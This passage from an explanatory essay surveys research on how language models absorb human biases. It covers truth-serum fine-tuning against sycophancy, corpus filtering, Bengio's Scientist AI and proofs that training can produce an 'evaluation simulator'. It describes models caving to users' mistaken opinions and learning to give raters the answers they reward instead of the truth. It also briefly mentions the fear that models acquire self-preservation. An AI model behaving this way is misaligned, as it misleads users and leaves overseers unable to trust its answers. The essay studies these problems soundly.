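Simply instructing the models to avoid a bias made their choices in opinion questions much less dependent on the order of the options, but lowered their accuracy on judgement tasks by 4.4 percentage points.

### Rewards based on the truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predict, offers a training signal for questions without an answer key. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used it to make a model less likely to give in to a user's mistaken opinion. The model received a true-or-false question together with the user's view and wrote 64 responses. Each response gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward combined

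ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share)

with a score for the accuracy of the prediction. Suppose 40% of the responses reject the user's view when all of them predicted 25%. Rejecting it then earns ln(40/25) = 0.47 from the first part, and agreeing earns ln(60/75) = −0.22, although agreement is more common. Training then followed the same steps as with a verifiable reward.

In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the truth-serum method reduced the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion from 23% to 4%. Accuracy on questions with a stated opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy on questions without one fell by two points. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth of the computing power, so the truth-serum method is mainly of interest when correct answers are unavailable.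 Three of the four other models tested showed little change on these questions.

It is unclear how much of the success comes from the truth serum's logic. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions worked nearly as well, even though that reward does not directly depend on the answer. With only the first part of the reward, the model came to give the same answer to every question. Mytsyk and colleagues tested general ability only by measuring accuracy on the same kind of true-or-false question, so it is unknown whether the training harmed other abilities.

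The reward also can't correct an error that the model has already learned. Mytsyk and colleagues state that it would preserve a mistaken belief, because it pushes responses towards what the model's knowledge best supports. If all 64 responses make the same mistake and confidently predict that the others will too, every reward is zero and the training doesn't change the model. The method can stop a model from adopting a gambler's belief that black is due only if the model has already learned that past spins don't affect the next one.

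### Filtering and rewriting the corpus

Developers could also try to remove errors before pretraining, either by deleting texts that contain them or by having a model rewrite them. A filter could miss many of the errors and still help. If 40 texts are correct and 45 share a wrong answer, deleting six of the 45 is enough to make the correct answer the most common. In a corpus with the same mix of answers as Tversky and Kahneman's 95 students, the filter would have to delete at least 33 of the 53 texts that call the hospitals equal and at least one of the 21 that choose the larger hospital.

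Somebody has to decide which texts are wrong, and a filter that shares the common error can make that error more prevalent. Suppose such a filter keeps 90% of the texts containing that error and 50% of the others. The 45 wrong texts shrink to about 40 and the 40 correct ones to 20, so the error's share of these texts rises from 53% to 67%.

Existing filters reflect particular ideas of quality. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues reconstructed the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and applied it to American high-school newspapers. It favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, and its ratings did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources. A language model used as a filter can also pass on its own biases, as Gupta and colleagues suspect happened with Qwen2.5.

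Deleting errors can also remove useful information. An article that debunks the gambler's fallacy has to describe it, so a crude filter might delete the explanation along with the mistake. Rewriting can remove a sign that a claim is doubtful, for example by correcting the spelling and grammar of a gambler's post but leaving the faulty reasoning intact.

A filter doesn't have to rely on its makers' opinions when an outside check exists. A program can recalculate the sums in a text, or compare an old forecast with what happened. But it can't detect anchoring by examining each estimate separately.

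## Proposals to separate what people say from what is true

Filtering a corpus requires a developer to decide which texts are wrong before training begins. Another option is to keep the texts but record each one as something a person said. For example, "a gambler wrote that black is due" is true even though the gambler is wrong, so a model can learn from that sentence without learning to assert that black is due.

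*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) includes this idea in a proposed design called Scientist AI, which would explain the world from observations instead of imitating or pleasing people. The system would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

Their main concern is safety. They fear that systems trained to imitate people will acquire human drives such as self-preservation. But the design is also relevant to reasoning errors. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the system, presents it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a way to learn from human text without absorbing "human goals and biases as if they were established facts".

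### From a statement to a hidden variable

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design formally. Applied to a forum post claiming that black is due after six reds, it would work like this:

1. A program converts the post into a record. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements become factual observations. Nearly everything else, including this post, becomes a communication act, which states who said what, where and when.
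2. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that could account for the record. It must include the claim itself, "black is more likely than red after six reds". It can add others, such as "many gamblers expect the colours to even out".
3. The Predictor, a neural network, estimates the probability of each hidden statement. Training adjusts these estimates so that they explain the records and agree with one another.
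4. A user asks whether black is more likely, in the format reserved for facts. The Predictor answers directly or averages over several sets of hidden statements.

A question about roulette therefore has a different format from a question about what a gambler would write, and the two can have different answers. An ordinary model may learn to recognize careful sources by their style, but next-word training does not separate a request for the truth from a request for a likely continuation.

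The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a claim given a prior and all the records. Next-word training makes an answer more probable the more often similar texts contain it, whereas in the posterior, repetition is only evidence, and may be weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page containing the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record that the page contains this claim is true, but the claim itself should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. Records also include the author, venue and date, so the Predictor can learn how reliable each source is.

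### The argument for accuracy

If the conversion is correct, the training data contain only true statements, even when the people quoted are wrong. Bengio and colleagues then argue that facts will usually be the best explanation for what people say. If a chemical compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain why a laboratory reported it, why a textbook repeats it and why a foreign newspaper agrees. Without the fact, a model would need a separate explanation for each text. They also prove that if the Predictor approaches the posterior during training, it will rarely be confident where the posterior is not.

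This argument depends on several assumptions:

- As the dataset grows, it reveals everything about how the world works that observable facts could reveal.
- The Predictor understands "X is true" as a statement about X, and not about what people say of X.
- Hidden facts play a central role in the theories that best explain the text.
- Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior, which is usually impossible to calculate exactly.

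Cognitive biases are the hardest case for the assumption about hidden facts. Gamblers write "black is due" because of their psychology, not because of how roulette wheels behave, so the Explainer would have to propose a psychological fact to explain their posts. It could, since the same mistaken expectation about chance also explains similar posts about lotteries and coin flips. But a false theory of roulette can be just as simple, and in Krestnikov's experiments, models did not favor correct algebra over an equally simple false rule. Those experiments used ordinary models without hidden variables, so the results don't refute the assumption, but they are a reason to test it.

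Bengio and colleagues call their Predictor honest because the effects of an answer don't influence which answer it gives. They acknowledge that poor data or a bad prior can still make its answers wrong. This can happen even if it computes the posterior perfectly.

They also reply to several objections, including that many statements concern taste or morality, where people disagree about whether there is a truth to find. They would record "Red is the best color" as something its author said, and they do not promise that the system would arrive at moral truth. The design therefore offers little help with preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble.

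Another objection is that almost every record outside science would be a communication act, which would give the Predictor little practice with facts. They answer that the Explainer must always include the claim itself, so the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true even if no record states it as a fact. Scientific theories would also count as claims, so the system would not have to accept the current consensus. They say that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and that the system should withhold answers when it is very uncertain.

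The largest gap is the conversion step, for which Bengio and colleagues list requirements but do not provide a finished algorithm. The Predictor treats every factual observation as certain, so if the program recorded a common misconception as a fact, no amount of other evidence could correct it. Treating most sources as communication acts by default reduces this risk. But measurements usually reach a corpus through texts that people wrote, so the program would still have to select which reports to treat as fact.

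The formal paper contains no experiments, but it proposes tests, such as checking whether the Predictor's answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

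### Ten authors who agree

Whether the design would correct a shared error depends on how the Predictor explains agreement. Suppose ten authors all assert X, which has a prior probability of 0.5. Each would assert X with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, so one assertion multiplies the odds of X by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. If the authors judged independently, ten assertions multiply the odds by 1.75¹⁰, or about 269, and

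P(X | ten assertions) = 269 / (269 + 1) ≈ 0.996

If nine of them copied the tenth, there is only one independent assertion, and the probability is 1.75/2.75, or 0.64. If a bias makes people equally likely to assert X whether or not it is true, their assertions are no evidence for X, and the probability stays at 0.5.

The last column of the table adds a test result against X, one that is 19 times as likely if X is false as if X is true.

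| Why the ten authors agree | Probability of X | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|
| They judged independently | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| Nine copied the tenth | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| They share a bias unrelated to the truth of X | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A predictor that treats a shared bias as independent testimony uses the first row when it should use the last. It gives X a probability near 1 before the test and 0.93 after it, when the probability after the test should be 0.05. More text makes the error worse, and with 20 such authors the predictor would still give X a probability above 0.999 after the test. Recording the assertions as communication acts does not prevent this error, because all ten are accurate records of what was said.

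A predictor can avoid the worst overconfidence only if it considers the possibility that its sources are not independent. Suppose it starts with a probability of just 1% that all ten authors copied one source. Ten matching assertions are much more likely if the authors copied than if they judged independently, so the probability of copying rises to 28% and the probability of X falls from 0.996 to about 0.89. If the initial probability of copying is 50%, the probability of X falls to 0.65.

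Copying often leaves clues, such as identical wording. A shared bias may leave fewer, because people can independently make the same mistake in their own words. Evidence that people go wrong on similar questions can lower the probability that claim X is true towards 0.5. Lowering it below 0.5 requires evidence about X itself, such as a measurement or calculation.

The answer to Tversky and Kahneman's hospital question can be calculated, and Scientist AI would record the result as a factual observation. Anchored estimates are harder to handle because a text may not mention the number its author had just seen. The Explainer might propose that people are generally prone to anchoring, but that does not show whether a given estimate is too high or too low.

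### Getting a model to report what it believes

A model might work out that a popular belief is wrong and still give the popular answer because its training rewarded that answer. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of training a system to report its own beliefs. A language model may not have beliefs to report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) represents a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that has to account for several of a model's actions at once. If such a number predicts the actions well, the model has a belief in a useful sense.

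Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest answers, which state what the system considers most probable. If an irrelevant number has pulled a model's estimate towards it, the model can report that estimate honestly and still be wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge would therefore reveal a model's beliefs without correcting them.

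One of their examples is a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Suppose the engineer labels all the training code correctly. The system can then earn full reward either by judging the code or by predicting the engineer's verdict. The two strategies give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such code.

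Friedl and colleagues call a system that predicts the verdict an evaluation simulator. They prove two results about when training produces one:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system becomes an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless something in the training favours an honest system over an equally capable dishonest one.

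The first result is especially relevant to cognitive biases, because these biases make an evaluator's mistakes predictable from the question. If raters consistently reward the answer "black is due", a capable system will learn to give them that answer, even if it has worked out the right probability.

The second result shows that feedback on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even when all the feedback is correct. It does not show that honest systems are impossible or even unlikely. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on methods that examine a model's internal activity, which might provide the missing information.

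They say that their results also apply to Scientist AI. However, the 2026 version of the design requires a training objective whose only perfect solution is the posterior, for hidden claims as well as for records, and it does not rely on evaluators' approval. An objective that met this requirement would favour the honest system over an evaluation simulator, so the second result would not apply. It is still unknown whether a practical objective can come close enough.

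Bengio and colleagues claim to have solved the problem only partly. The Explainer must express its reasoning in explicit statements, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. An explanation that merely sounds plausible should therefore raise the loss. But they acknowledge that the network could encode beliefs that never appear in such statements.

### Data, objective or network

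These proposals change different parts of a system, though people sometimes describe them all as new architectures. Recording claims as claims changes the training data. Aiming for the posterior and using verifiable rewards both change the objective. A new architecture in the narrow sense changes the network itself, for example how its layers connect or which words each step can use.

Scientist AI changes the data and the objective, and adds an Explainer alongside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues compare a single pass through a neural network to fast, intuitive thinking, which can be inconsistent and unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The Explainer is therefore meant to provide slower reasoning, in steps that the Predictor can evaluate.

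They think the Predictor could use the same architectures, dataset and computing power as a standard language model and, if training succeeds, predict text just as well. They would train it from scratch, but they think experiments that start from an existing language model could provide useful evidence.

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) makes a more general case for changing the training objective. A lie that appears a million times in a corpus becomes probable, and more text of the same kind may only reinforce a bias. Lopez-Paz proposes judging a statement by its invariance, meaning whether it still holds when circumstances change. The idea comes partly from physics. An object's length depends on how fast the observer is moving relative to it, but a certain combination of distance and time is the same for every observer and so has a better claim to be objective.

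The bias score is a simple test of invariance, since an estimate that changes with the number on a wheel of fortune fails it. But in cases like the hospital question, the wrong answer can be more invariant than the correct one. Students who say that the two hospitals are equally likely to have unusual days could give that answer whatever the hospitals' sizes, while the correct answer depends on which is smaller. Someone has to decide which changes should not affect the answer, and people who share the students' bias would wrongly include changes in sample size.

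Other proposals would change the network. Lopez-Paz points out that the usual output layer needs infinitely large internal values to express complete certainty, and says that extreme values make models generalise poorly to unfamiliar data. Finding a better output layer is an open problem. A more direct argument for changing the network concerns causal masking, which restricts the model to preceding text and which Song and colleagues link to sensitivity to order. Both proposals address real weaknesses, but neither gives a network a way to recognise that many authors share an error.

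The best evidence that existing networks may be enough comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested whether current models already have the consistency that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. In one task, a model read reports on a claim from one to three sources, along with each source's track record. In separate calls, it estimated the probability of the claim, the probability that a particular source was careful, and the probability of the claim if that source was careful or careless. Consistent answers satisfy

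P(X) = P(careful) × P(X | careful) + P(careless) × P(X | careless)

Across several kinds of task, the two sides differed on average by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were less consistent, and rewording the questions did not fix this. Longer reasoning did not explain the difference, since the two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens per answer and DeepSeek used 16,900.

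Some existing models can therefore reason consistently about a hidden variable, such as a source's reliability, without special training. But consistency is weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model that treated ten biased authors as independent could reach 0.996 by both routes and pass the test perfectly. Inconsistency is still a useful warning, since larger inconsistencies went with larger errors in every model in Potash's results. The tasks supplied each source's track record and did not require models to discover that several sources shared a bias.

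*Truth in Contrast* (2026) also uses an existing language model. It compares the probability the model assigns to a claim's wording after a description of factual statements with the probability it assigns after a description of non-factual ones. If familiar wording makes the claim ten times too probable in both cases, dividing one probability by the other cancels the distortion. Division would not cancel the effect of popularity on a misconception that people usually present as fact, because that popularity would mainly raise the first probability.

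A different network might be better at finding and using evidence against such a misconception. But if ten authors would assert X equally often whether or not X is true, their assertions alone support a probability of 0.5, no matter which network processes them.
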